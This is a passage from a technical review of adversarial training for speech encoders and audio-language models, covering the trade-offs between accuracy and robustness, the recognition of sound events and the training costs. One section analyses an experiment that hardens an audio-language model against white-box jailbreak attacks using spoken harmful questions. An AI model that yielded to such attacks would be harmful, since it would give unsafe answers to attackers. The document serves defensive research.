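The emotion figures are worse than they look, because a classifier that always gave the most common of the four emotions would be right at least a quarter of the time under any attack. Stabilising all the layers of wav2vec 2.0 gives a robust accuracy of 26.5%, and widening the margins raises it to 29.6%. Full adversarial training reaches 38.7%. Guessing would almost never identify a speaker, so 37.7% is a real improvement on 0.5% for that task, but it's far too low for a system that has to withstand a determined attacker.

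Training the classifier on attacked recordings while keeping the hardened encoder frozen is a poor way to close the gap. For wav2vec 2.0, accuracy on all four tasks is lower than with full adversarial training, slightly on clean recordings and by 7 to 13 points on attacked ones.

An older experiment suggests that much of the weakness lies in the classifiers. In *Characterizing the Adversarial Vulnerability of Speech Self-Supervised Learning*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) attacked undefended encoders without knowing the task, by moving the average of all the layers as far as possible. They used recordings that the systems had classified correctly before the attack. With wav2vec 2.0, 81% of the speaker answers and 79% of the emotion answers were still correct afterwards, but only 66% of the keyword answers and 56% of the intent answers were. This is the reverse of the order above. Speaker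 and emotion classifiers seem to be fragile mainly when an attacker can target their decision boundaries, which fits tasks that require distinguishing over a thousand similar voices or emotions that blend into one another. The attacks also had different size limits from those above, so only the order is comparable.

A developer who keeps the classifier private may therefore face weaker attacks than those in the table. Those attacks also succeed if they cause any wrong answer, while an impostor has to be mistaken for one particular person, which is harder.

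### Speaker recognisers trained against attacks

Earlier researchers trained whole speaker recognisers adversarially. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network with 219,000 parameters to tell apart 251 LibriSpeech readers. In *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training*, Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of network and data but trained for longer. Their hybrid method chooses perturbations that together raise the loss, move the network's outputs and favour the most likely wrong speaker. Both groups allowed perturbations at about 30 dB. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Jati's group used attacks of 100 steps, and Pal's used 40.

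| Training | Jati, clean | Jati, attacked | Pal, clean | Pal, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94 | 0 | 99.6 | 0 |
| Adversarial, one step | 82 | 0 | 97.6 | 9.6 |
| Adversarial, ten steps | 92 | 43 | 97.3 | 75.6 |
| Hybrid, ten steps | – | – | 97.7 | 78.8 |

Ten-step adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about two points in both experiments. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, this meant six times as many errors, because the ordinary network made so few. The baseline in the experiment by Jati and colleagues is less certain, since the same small network reached 98% in another of their tests.

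One-step training gave a poor trade-off in both. In Jati and colleagues' experiments, it lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and stopped none of the 100-step attacks. Using less compute to search for perturbations therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller loss of clean accuracy, even though the transcribers trained with single-step perturbations had no measurable loss. Jati and colleagues also tried a direct penalty on sensitivity, which raised clean accuracy to 96% but again gave no protection against the strongest attack. They trained this model for 2,500 passes over the data instead of 30, so the extra training may account for some of the improvement.

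These tests are easier than VoxCeleb1 because the networks had to recognise audiobook readers using other passages read by the same people. That probably explains why robust accuracy reached 79% here but only 53% with full adversarial training of a much larger encoder.

*Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026) reports similar losses for detectors of synthetic speech, which also depend on fine acoustic detail. It uses the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a detector wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often. Training against filters chosen to fool the detector cut this rate under attack from 14.0% to 6.9%, but raised it on clean recordings by 1.1 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the test set. The average across the tests did not improve. A version trained on additive perturbations at 30 dB had the same or lower error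 rates on clean recordings, but it gave no protection against the filters on real-world recordings.

Speaker verification systems, which decide whether two recordings come from the same person, also remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that adversarial training requires computing new examples and retraining for every system. They instead train a small network to add protective noise to each recording, without changing the recogniser. Adding the noise takes about 14 milliseconds per second of audio. An encoder adversarially trained once for many tasks partly answers their objection, but it hasn't been tested on speaker verification.

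There is less evidence on emotion. *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models* (Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras, 2024) found that every attack tested significantly reduced accuracy, with only minor differences between languages or between men and women. *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition* (2018) compared adversarial training with a defence based on a generative network and found that the generative defence did consistently better. For emotion in music, *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) used adversarial batches only in every fifth pass over the data, because early trials showed that this balanced clean performance against robustness.

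### From the encoder to the answer

A loss of two to five points in the encoder may be hard to notice in an audio-language model that makes little use of tone. Koduru and colleagues found that a linear classifier could identify the speaking style about 80% of the time from the internal vectors of Qwen2-Audio, an open audio-language model. When they asked the model to describe the tone, it was right 20% of the time. It described "Go to hell!" as angry or disgusted in six of the seven styles. Qwen2.5-Omni, which also learns to produce speech, was right 54% of the time, so a loss in the encoder could lower its accuracy more.

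But a finished audio-language model could also lose more accuracy than the classification tests suggest. Those tests used new classifiers that could adjust to the hardened encoder's vectors, but the developer would have to retrain the adapter for the language model to do the same.

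## Sound events and spoken questions in audio-language models

An audio-language model may have to detect a smoke alarm, name an instrument or answer a spoken question. In most published experiments, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on environmental sounds, often by more than it lowered accuracy on speaker or emotion recognition. It raised scores for bird calls, however. These experiments all tested encoders or classifiers on their own. No published study appears to have tested sound recognition in an audio-language model with an adversarially trained encoder.

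### Background sound in Whisper

Whisper learned from transcripts alone, without labels for non-speech sounds, but its encoder still represents them. *Whisper-AT* (Gong, Khurana and colleagues, 2023) froze a large Whisper model and trained a linear classifier on each of its 32 encoder layers to recognise the sounds in ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes, such as dog barks and sirens. The best layer differed from class to class. In the other speech recognition models tested, accuracy fell in the deeper layers, but Whisper's deepest layer still carried much of the information about the sounds.

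A model that uses only the encoder's last layer misses some of the encoder's information about sounds. A linear classifier reached 87.0% on ESC-50 with the last layer's average over time and 90.2% with a learned mixture of all the layers. The gap was wider on AudioSet, a much larger collection of YouTube clips with 527 possible labels, where the last layer scored 20.3 and the mixture 32.4 in mean average precision. This measures how well a classifier ranks clips that contain a sound above clips that don't (100 is perfect). An audio-language model that uses only the last layer may recover more than this classifier could, because it receives the layer's vectors for every time step instead of a single average.

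Whisper's transcripts may also depend on this information. Gong and colleagues mixed speech with each class of sound and found that WER tended to rise less for sounds that a classifier could recognise from the encoder's representations. Whisper did badly with nearly all the sounds that the classifier could not recognise. It also did badly with some recognisable sounds, probably because those sounds overlap heavily with speech. They infer that the encoder represents the type of noise and that Whisper then uses this information to transcribe the speech.

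Adversarial training on speech could make an audio-language model worse at detecting quiet background sounds, because a distant alarm, like an adversarial perturbation, is a quiet addition to the recording. The perturbations allowed in training are usually quieter than an audible alarm, so training doesn't directly teach the encoder to ignore alarms. But the encoder's reduced sensitivity to perturbations may extend to somewhat louder sounds, and a preservation term computed only on speech would do little to prevent that.

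In the Polish results, TransferBreaker reduced the rise in Whisper's WER in babble, which is some indirect evidence against severe damage. If Whisper tolerates noise by recognising it, the robust version probably still recognises babble. But adversarial training could instead have made the encoder discard noise, which would improve transcripts and make the encoder less useful for describing sounds. A linear classifier on the frozen robust encoder could distinguish these cases with little compute.

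### How the training recordings matter

Fine-tuning can change how well a model recognises sounds even without adversarial examples. In *VoxPrivacy*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Kimi-Audio, an open audio-language model, to keep one user's secrets from another. They updated its Whisper encoder and adapter on about 4,300 hours of synthetic conversations. They trained a second version on the same conversations and more than 1,500 hours of general data, including transcription, emotion recognition, sound classification and questions about audio. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except in the last row. MMAU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about recordings.

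| Test | Original | Conversations only | Conversations and general data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocal sounds, such as coughs and laughter | 94.4 | 85.9 | 94.3 |
| MMAU, sound | 69.6 | 66.8 | 68.6 |
| MMAU, music | 58.9 | 57.7 | 59.1 |
| MMAU, speech | 61.3 | 58.8 | 60.1 |
| LibriSpeech, WER | 1.3 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

Training on conversations alone lowered accuracy on vocal sounds by 8.5 points and on MMAU's sound questions by 2.8. It also made transcription errors nearly five times as common, even though all the training data was speech. Much of the damage therefore probably came from the narrowness of the task, not just the absence of other sounds. Adding general data prevented nearly all of the damage. Adversarial training on one narrow task would carry the same risk, in addition to any effects of the perturbations.

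Adding non-speech sounds to the training data may even improve the encoder. In *Whisper-AuT*, Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all of Whisper-large-v3 on about 20 million recordings, again without adversarial examples. The recordings were 80% speech, 10% environmental sound and 10% music. They trained the model to transcribe the speech and caption everything else, then discarded the text decoder. With a linear classifier on the frozen encoder, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 77.5% on ESC-50, from 81.0% to 86.0% on musical genres and from 87.6% to 88.3% on spoken keywords.

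The music test has only 200 clips, so the improvement of ten clips could be chance. The ESC-50 improvement is much too large to be chance, but it may be due as much to the classifier as to the encoder. Gong and colleagues got 87.0% from an earlier Whisper's last layer without changing the encoder. One possible reason is that Whisper normally pads short clips with silence to 30 seconds, so an average over a padded five-second clip would be mostly silence. Qiu and colleagues don't say whether they left the padding out.

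They also did not train a version on speech alone, which would have separated the effect of the mixture from that of further training. Nor have they yet put the encoder into an audio-language model. Still, the remedy looks easy to apply to the adversarial training that Mousavi and colleagues use. That training needs no labels, so a developer could add music and street noise to the training recordings without captioning them. Whether this would preserve sound recognition is untested.

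### Adversarial training on environmental sounds

The closest experiment to adversarial training of an audio-language model's encoder uses LanguageBind, a set of encoders that place images, video, sound and other inputs in the same vector space as text. LanguageBind can label a sound by finding the class name with the most similar vector. *RLBind* (Lu, 2025) first trained the audio encoder with FARE, which keeps the vectors for perturbed inputs close to the original vectors for the clean inputs. It then trained the encoder with class labels on both clean and perturbed clips. The table gives accuracy on ESC-50 in per cent. The encoder treats a spectrogram as an image, so the perturbation limits are in brightness levels out of 255 and have no direct equivalent in decibels.

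| Training | Clean | Attacked, limit 2 | Attacked, limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 94.8 | 19.5 | 14.3 |
| FARE, limit 2 | 88.3 | 38.5 | 17.3 |
| FARE, limit 4 | 83.8 | 26.3 | 14.5 |
| FARE, limit 2, then labels | 88.5 | 41.3 | 18.0 |
| FARE, limit 4, then labels | 92.5 | 34.3 | 18.0 |

FARE lowered clean accuracy by 6.5 points at the smaller limit and 11 at the larger one. Training with the labels reduced these drops to 6.3 and 2.3 points. Every hardened version did worse than the original on clean audio, although Lu presents the method as improving clean accuracy across all four kinds of input.

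The smaller losses are probably underestimates, because the second stage trained the encoder on the ESC-50 classes and the original encoder never had that training. On images, the same stage without adversarial examples reached 79.8%, compared with 75.4% for the full method at the smaller limit. Lu reports no such comparison for audio. The test set has only about 400 clips, so a single clip changes accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point.

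The protection was also weak. Training FARE with the larger limit reduced clean accuracy more than training with the smaller one, and it also gave worse results under both attacks. Stronger training perturbations should normally help against strong attacks, so this training probably went badly, perhaps because it made only one pass over a small collection. The accuracies reported under attack may also be too high. When Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) attacked the original LanguageBind with a broader set of methods in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, its accuracy on ESC-50 fell to 10.9% at the smaller limit and 4.1% at the larger.

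Their own defence leaves the encoder frozen and trains a small network on its output. They tested it on UniBind, a model similar to LanguageBind, whose accuracy on clean ESC-50 clips was 70.6% without the defence. Training the network only on attacked clips reduced clean accuracy to 40.1% with a classification loss and to 19.5% with a loss that pulls vectors towards the original ones. When the loss covered clean clips too, clean accuracy was 63.5%. So clean accuracy can fall sharply even with a frozen encoder if the layers after it are trained only on attacked clips.

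The robust accuracies in this experiment are hard to believe. With the classification loss, accuracy under attack was 35.4% at a limit of 2 brightness levels and 48.3% at a limit of 8, and the second figure is higher than the accuracy on clean clips. An attacker with the larger limit can use every perturbation that the smaller one allows, so a competent attack can't become less effective. Liao, Ren and colleagues computed their training attacks in advance, and the network probably learned to recognise their pattern. They also appear to have trained on all of ESC-50, including the test clips.

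Small classifiers lost more. In *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020) trained six networks designed for images on four kinds of spectrogram, using ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K, which has 8,732 short clips of city sounds in ten classes. Ordinary accuracy was 64% to 72% on ESC-50 and 86% to 91% on UrbanSound8K. Adversarial training lowered it by 7 to 25 points on ESC-50 (17 on average) and by 9 to 29 on UrbanSound8K (20 on average), assuming the reported drops are in percentage points.

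In return, attacks succeeded only about half the time when Alfonso Sallo and colleagues limited the size of the perturbation. Without a limit, attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time, but they needed perturbations 1.4 to 2.9 times as large as before adversarial training. Sallo and colleagues report these success rates instead of robust accuracy. They computed each training perturbation in a single step and seem to have given clean recordings no weight in the loss. Single-step training also gave a poor trade-off between accuracy and robustness in the small speaker recogniser that Jati and colleagues tested, so these drops in accuracy are weak evidence of what would happen to a large pretrained encoder trained with a preservation term.

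Bird calls are the exception, because adversarial training improved their classification. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained two networks mostly on clear recordings of individual birds. They tested them on continuous recordings from fixed microphones, with background noise and overlapping calls. The ordinary and adversarial versions used the same data and augmentation, so the comparison is fair. Across seven test sets, adversarial training raised mean average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and to 0.42 for the other. On the set with the largest gain, the second network's score rose from 0.25 to 0.32. Scores barely changed on a set where the ordinary networks already reached 0.68.

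This fits the results for noisy speech, where adversarial training also helped most on the hardest recordings. But the bird networks gained little resistance to attack. The researchers trained them with single-step perturbations of up to 0.1 in spectrogram units. On a scale where 1 means that an attack has no effect, the better network scored 0.15 under a ten-step attack a tenth as large as those used in training, and less than 0.01 under an attack half as large. The training method also perturbs the network's weights, which may account for part of the improvement on clean recordings. As with the transcribers that Qi and colleagues trained, these results give no evidence that a network can gain strong protection without losing accuracy.

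### Spoken questions and jailbreaks

Alexos and colleagues trained a complete audio-language model to refuse harmful requests rather than to recognise sounds. Its encoder is a 24-layer conformer, which combines convolution with the Transformer, and its language model is a FLAN-T5 with either 800 million or 3 billion parameters. They first trained the system to transcribe 960 hours of LibriSpeech, then to answer 150 hours of harmless spoken questions. For adversarial training, they alternated four hours of harmful questions with 25, 50 or 150 hours of the harmless ones. All the questions were synthetic speech.

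They tested each model on 66 new harmful questions under a white-box attack of 50 steps. The safety rate is the percentage of answers that another language model judged safe, and the relevance rate is the percentage it judged relevant to the question.

| Training | 800M, safety | 800M, relevance | 3B, safety | 3B, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 4.5 | 53 | 12.1 | 78 |
| Ordinary safety tuning | 7.6 | 69 | 48.5 | 83 |
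| Adversarial, 25 hours harmless | 25.8 | 75 | 18.2 | 77 |
| Adversarial, 50 hours harmless | 33.3 | 79 | 60.6 | 84 |
| Adversarial, 150 hours harmless | 19.7 | 81 | 71.2 | 86 |

With the larger language model and all the harmless data, adversarial training raised the safety rate from 48.5% to 71.2%, a gain of 15 questions out of 66. With only 25 hours of harmless data, the same model was much less safe than after ordinary safety tuning. The smaller model did best with 50 hours. Alexos and colleagues suggest that it overfits when given more, but the best amount is uncertain because they used one small test set and did not repeat the runs.

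The judge also missed 35% of the answers that four people considered unsafe in a check of 100. If it missed the same share everywhere and never marked a safe answer as unsafe, the larger model's safety rates would be about 56% after adversarial training and 21% after ordinary tuning. The adversarially trained model would still be safer, but it would give unsafe answers to nearly half the attacked questions.

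Relevance was 86% after adversarial training and 83% after ordinary safety tuning, a difference of about two questions. All the questions were harmful and under attack. A refusal can be a relevant answer to a harmful question, so a model that refuses more often may score higher without being more useful. The test can't show whether the extra safety made the model worse at answering harmless questions or led it to refuse some of them.

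The comparison may also favour adversarial training because the two methods used different data. As Alexos and colleagues describe it, ordinary safety tuning used only harmful questions, while adversarial training alternated between harmful and harmless ones. The harmless questions alone could have kept the answers more relevant. A fair baseline would alternate between the same two sets without perturbing either.

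Without an attack, the larger model's safety rate was 100% after adversarial training and 97% after ordinary tuning, a difference of two questions. Alexos and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training did not unnecessarily reduce performance on clean input, but they measured only safety on that input. They report no word error rate after adversarial training and no tests of sound or emotion recognition. The encoder had learned from audiobooks and spoken questions, not labelled sounds, so it may have had little ability to recognise sounds in the first place.

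The encoder may not even have changed. Both kinds of safety training used LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and trains small additional matrices alongside them. Alexos and colleagues give the size of these matrices but not which layers received them. If only the language model received them, the encoder's vectors stayed the same, and the experiment doesn't measure how making an encoder robust affects its other abilities. If the encoder received them too, some of those abilities may have suffered, but no test was run that would detect it.

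### Benchmarks that could expose a loss

An audio version of Schlarmann and colleagues' LLaVA test would put a robust Whisper encoder into an existing audio-language model and compare it with an encoder fine-tuned on the same recordings without adversarial examples. Repeating the comparison with a retrained adapter would show how much of the performance loss occurs because the encoder's vectors are unfamiliar to the adapter rather than because they lack information.

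MMAU suits such a test because it scores sound, music and speech separately, but it may not be very sensitive to damage. In the Kimi-Audio experiment, accuracy on MMAU's sound questions fell by only a third as much as accuracy on vocal sounds. The short version of MMAU has 1,000 questions, about a third of them on sound, so a two-point loss in sound accuracy would be about seven questions. A direct classification test such as ESC-50 or AudioSet should accompany it.

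A harder benchmark can reveal damage to an encoder only if the model scores clearly above chance to begin with. *Text-Prompted CLAP* (2026) compares scores on MMAU and a newer benchmark, MMAR. Qwen2-Audio scored 67.3% on sound questions and 56.3% on music questions in MMAU, but only 33.3% and 24.3% in MMAR. Its MMAR music score is about what guessing among four answers would give, so even a badly damaged encoder might not lower it. Audio Flamingo 3, which scored 53.3% on sound and 51.0% on music in MMAR, would be a better model for measuring such damage.

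A language model can also hide a loss by answering from what usually happens in a scene. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026) tests whether models report sounds that are absent from the audio. The attack success rate against Audio Flamingo 3 was 1.9% when the question asked about a random absent sound and 15.6% when the absent sound was chosen to be more misleading. Across all the models, attacks succeeded even more often when the question assumed the sound was present, such as by asking when a car horn occurs. If adversarial training makes the vectors less informative about sounds, a model may rely more on what usually happens in a scene, and the resulting errors would appear on these questions before ordinary ones.

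*WESR* (2026) could show whether adversarial training damages an encoder's timing information, which a classifier that averages over the whole clip can't detect. Its task requires a model to transcribe speech and mark vocal events exactly where they occur, between words or during them. Fine-tuning Whisper-large-v3 for this task took four hours on eight H100 processors, so repeating it with an adversarially trained encoder would be practical.

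Wang and colleagues list VoiceBench and SD-Eval among the tests of whether a model follows spoken instructions and gives relevant answers. The jailbreak experiment did not measure the model's usefulness. Running one of these tests on harmless, unperturbed questions before and after adversarial training would measure it.

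## Training time, memory and data

Standard adversarial fine-tuning takes about seven times as long as ordinary fine-tuning but needs little more memory. Most of the extra time goes into computing perturbations, so the number of times training runs data through the network roughly predicts the overhead.

### Counting the work in one training step

An ordinary training step consists of three computations of similar size. The forward pass runs the audio through the network and gives the loss. The backward pass carries the gradient of the loss back through the layers towards the input. The third computation determines how each weight should change. If each counts as one unit of compute, an ordinary step takes 3 units.

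An attack step changes the audio and leaves the weights alone, so it skips the third computation and costs 2 units. Ten attack steps cost 20. The developer then updates the weights on both the clean and the perturbed recording, at 3 units each, which brings the total to 26 units, or 8.7 times an ordinary step. With $K$ attack steps, the ratio is

$$\frac{2K+6}{3}$$

*Make Some Noise* (2022), which proposes a less compute-intensive method for image classifiers, describes this linear growth with the number of steps as the main downside of multi-step adversarial training.

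TransferBreaker needs more computation. Half of its updates compute the perturbation on the public model alone, which takes 20 units. The other half need gradients from both the public and the fine-tuned model at every attack step, which takes 40, so the average is 30. The two weight updates add 6 units, and the preservation term adds at most one more, for a forward pass through the frozen encoder. The total is about 37 units, or 12 times as much as an ordinary step.

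### Measured time and memory

Nafez and colleagues timed one epoch (one run through the training data) on about 30 hours of Polish speech. They used a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

| | Ordinary | Standard adversarial | TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time, relative to ordinary | 1 | 8.7 | 12.3 |
| Mid-sized Whisper, hours per epoch | 0.42 | 2.91 | 5.20 |
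| Mid-sized Whisper, relative | 1 | 6.9 | 12.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0, hours per epoch | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| wav2vec 2.0, relative | 1 | 7.1 | 12.9 |
| Mid-sized Whisper, peak memory (GB) | 17.2 | 18.9 | 21.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0, peak memory (GB) | 18.1 | 18.4 | 19.3 |

The standard method is somewhat faster than predicted, probably because every training step includes work that doesn't grow with the attack, such as loading audio and updating the weights. If that work takes 0.9 units, the predicted ratio falls to the measured 6.9. But the prediction for TransferBreaker then falls to 9.7, well below the measured 12.4, so its close match in the table is partly luck. The published totals don't show where the rest of TransferBreaker's time goes.

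Training Whisper for the full four epochs takes 1.7 hours with ordinary fine-tuning, 11.6 with the standard adversarial method and 20.8 with TransferBreaker. Nafez and colleagues also tried using both kinds of perturbation in every TransferBreaker update instead of choosing one at random. This took 40.5 hours, or 1.95 times as long, close to the 1.9 times predicted from the count. It changed word error rate by less than half a point on both clean and attacked speech.

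Some of this computation looks avoidable. The public model never changes, and the attack on it always starts from the unperturbed recording, so each epoch should produce the same perturbation for the same recording. A developer could compute these perturbations once and reuse them. Storing them would take about 3.5 GB for 30 hours of 16-bit audio. For the narrower defence that uses only the public model's perturbations, reuse would cut the average computation over four epochs from 26 units to 11. TransferBreaker would save less, because it has to recompute its second kind of perturbation as the fine-tuned model changes.

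Memory use grows little because the attack steps run one after another, and each can reuse the memory of the previous step. TransferBreaker also keeps a frozen copy of the public model in memory, but that copy needs no gradients or optimiser state. All six runs fit on the same card.

The adversarial versions used the same 30 hours of transcribed speech as the ordinary ones, so they needed no extra data. Ordinary fine-tuning on more data was a poor substitute for adversarial training. When Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech instead of 30, word error rate under attack fell by only four or five points, to about 82%. At the speed in the table, that run would take about 14 hours for Whisper. Standard adversarial fine-tuning on the 30 hours took slightly less time and lowered the rate to 44%, though on a different set of recordings.

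None of these methods slows the finished model. Adversarial training changes the values of the weights but not their number, and the frozen copy is no longer needed after training. A denoiser placed in front of a transcriber, by contrast, adds processing time to every recording.

### One robust encoder or one for each task

The training overhead matters less if many tasks can share the hardened encoder. Mousavi and colleagues hardened each encoder on 100 hours of unlabelled Common Voice speech for three epochs, with ten attack steps per perturbation. This took 18.9 hours on an RTX 4090. Widening a classifier's margins then took 0.37 hours per task, because the frozen encoder's outputs could be stored and reused for all 50 epochs. Full adversarial training took 10.7 hours per task.

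For $n$ tasks, the shared encoder takes $18.9+0.37n$ hours and separate training takes $10.7n$ hours, excluding the ordinary training of each classifier on the shared encoder. The shared encoder is slower for one task but slightly faster for two, at 19.6 hours against 21.4. For ten tasks, it takes 22.6 hours against 107. It is also less robust. With wav2vec 2.0, its average robust accuracy is 50%, compared with 63% for separate training.

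Nafez and colleagues needed a separate training run for each language, so training Whisper for three languages with TransferBreaker would take about 62 hours.

Testing against attacks takes further computation, which training times leave out. Mousavi and colleagues ran four attacks on each test recording, for a total of up to 400 steps, or about 800 units, while an ordinary test needs a single forward pass.

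### Single-step training

The most direct way to reduce computation is to generate each perturbation in a single step. The formula then gives 8 units, or 2.7 times an ordinary training step. If the attack starts from the clean recording, it can reuse the gradient from the clean update, which reduces the total to 6 units, or twice an ordinary training step.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that single-step training could match PGD training on images if each attack started from a random point. In 12 hours, they trained an ImageNet classifier that correctly classified 43% of attacked images. An earlier fast method had needed 50 hours to reach that level. Some of the speed came from general techniques for efficient training, which would also speed up multi-step training.

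They also named the main danger, catastrophic overfitting, in which a model suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step attack used in training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded a case in which accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a repeat with more frequent checkpoints, the collapse took only 75 batches, and accuracy on clean images rose during the collapse. A developer who watched only the training loss and clean accuracy would think training was going well.

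To guard against collapse, Pan keeps a running average of the weights and measures accuracy under a multi-step attack on held-out images after each epoch. If accuracy falls more than eight points below its best, training returns to the averaged weights. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this safeguard and none of four collapsed with it, although four runs are too few to rule out a high failure rate. Training with the safeguard took 1.05 hours per run, compared with about two hours for PGD training, and produced models about as robust as the best multi-step version.

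Jati et al. and Pal et al. both found that speaker recognisers did badly against strong attacks after single-step adversarial training. Pal et al.'s single-step model had 57% accuracy under a single-step attack but only 15% under a ten-step attack. With ten-step training, accuracy was 89% and 78%. The single-step model's drop in accuracy resembles catastrophic overfitting, but without results from during training, we can't tell whether the model lost its robustness during training or never became robust.

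Multi-step training can also fail. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) reports that PGD training did not converge when the perturbation could exceed 0.01 in waveform units. Single-step training with a limit of 0.1 produced a model that did better on attacked recordings than on clean ones, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the attack.

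Sun et al. and Kürzinger et al. both used single-step perturbations for transcription. Kürzinger et al. perturbed so few batches that, by the same count, the second half of their training was just 5% to 8% slower. They varied the step size at random to avoid overfitting to one perturbation size, but their comparison with a larger network leaves the benefit unclear.

Single gradient steps may work less well on speech than on images. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) tried to make a recurrent transcriber output a chosen sentence and found that following the initial gradient reduced the loss at first but soon stopped helping. The paper attributed this to the non-linear audio features and the many recurrent steps. A single step could still cause arbitrary errors, which is closer to what adversarial training of a transcriber needs.

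Current speech encoders are Transformers, which may be less prone to catastrophic overfitting than convolutional networks. *SORA* (2026) trained small vision Transformers with a fast method and found less of the loss distortion associated with this failure than in convolutional networks. Its experiments used small image datasets, so they are only a reason to try single-step training on a speech encoder and check it regularly with a multi-step attack on held-out recordings.

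### Reusing gradients

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. The method trains on the same batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up, and cuts the number of epochs by the same factor. Each run through the network takes the usual 3 units, and the total stays close to that of ordinary training. On two datasets of small images, the paper reports robustness comparable to PGD training, with training 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods.

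The benchmark results that Pan collected support this on those two datasets, but not on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. Under a strong set of attacks, "free" training and PGD training both reached 44.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, "free" training reached 13.5% and PGD training 17.0%.

"Free" adversarial training is hard to combine with fine-tuning, which usually lasts only a few epochs. If a developer would normally train for four epochs and keeps the total fixed, each batch can be repeated at most four times in a row, after which the model never sees it again. Ten repeats would take two and a half times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Reusing gradients can also destabilise training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reported this problem with image classifiers and suggested that it came from a mismatch in how the network normalised batches when computing attacks and when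 training. Whisper normalises each vector separately, so it should avoid that mismatch. No published speech experiment appears to have tested the method.

### Training fewer weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Alexos and colleagues used in their jailbreak experiment, trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. After training, the developer can merge these matrices into the original weights, so the model runs no slower. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) used LoRA to adapt Whisper to one person's speech, citing lower memory use and faster training. A review, *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), describes a wav2vec 2.0 fake-audio detector that matched full fine-tuning with 198 times fewer trainable weights.

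LoRA would save far more memory than time in adversarial training. It nearly eliminates the computation of weight gradients, the third unit of an ordinary training step, but every attack step still has to run forward and backward through the whole network. Total computation falls only from 26 units to about 24, or 8%.

LoRA could save a lot of memory. The mid-sized Whisper has roughly 800 million weights, and training with AdamW normally stores four numbers for each: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, that is about 13 GB of the 17.2 GB measured in ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA would remove most of the gradients and running averages. With TransferBreaker, it could also replace the separate frozen model, because switching off LoRA's added matrices restores the original.

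Such a small change to the weights may not be enough to make an encoder robust. The jailbreak experiment doesn't show whether it is, because LoRA may have changed only the language model.

Shortening the input would reduce the computation in each attack step. *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) attributes much of the computation to the large number of image patches that a Transformer processes. Dropping patches indiscriminately saved time but reduced robustness, so the method drops those that receive little attention. Whisper processes 1,500 time steps even for a five-second recording, most of them silence, so a speech version of the method might save a lot of computation. It would have to keep the quiet sounds that an audio-language model needs.

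### An encoder trained on millions of hours

The audio encoder of Qwen3-Omni, an open audio-language model, has about 600 million weights. Its developers trained it from scratch on 20 million hours of audio, according to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025). Qiu and colleagues note that the developers have not disclosed the computing time. As a rough guide, Qiu's group fine-tuned Whisper-large-v3 on 20 million recordings, going through them twice in about 23 hours on eight H200s, a type of data-centre processor. If Whisper padded every recording to 30 seconds, it processed the equivalent of 333,000 hours of audio in 184 processor-hours.

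The table applies that rate to a single epoch. This assumes that Qwen3-Omni's encoder needs as much compute per hour of audio as Whisper, and that adversarial training multiplies the compute by 8.7. The last column instead uses the rate from Mousavi and colleagues, whose adversarial training took 18.9 hours to process 300 hours of speech.

| Audio | Ordinary training, H200-hours | Adversarial training, H200-hours | Adversarial training, RTX 4090-hours |
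|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 hours (1%) | 110 | 960 | 12,600 |
| 20 million hours | 11,000 | 96,000 | 1.3 million |

The two estimates for adversarial training differ by a factor of 13, although the second comes from an encoder about half the size. The H200's much higher speed probably doesn't explain the whole gap, so either estimate could be several times too high or too low. Qwen3-Omni's encoder produces 12.5 vectors per second of audio, compared with Whisper's 50, so running it could take as little as a quarter of the computation. Running more than one epoch, or losing time coordinating many processors, would increase the training time.

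By the H200 estimate, adversarial training on all 20 million hours would take 1,000 processors four days. Fine-tuning on 1% of the audio would take eight processors five days, adding about 9% to the processor time of one ordinary epoch on the full data. Training on the hundred hours that Mousavi and colleagues used would take far less, but nobody has shown how much audio an encoder of this kind needs to become robust without losing what it learned from the rest of its training data.

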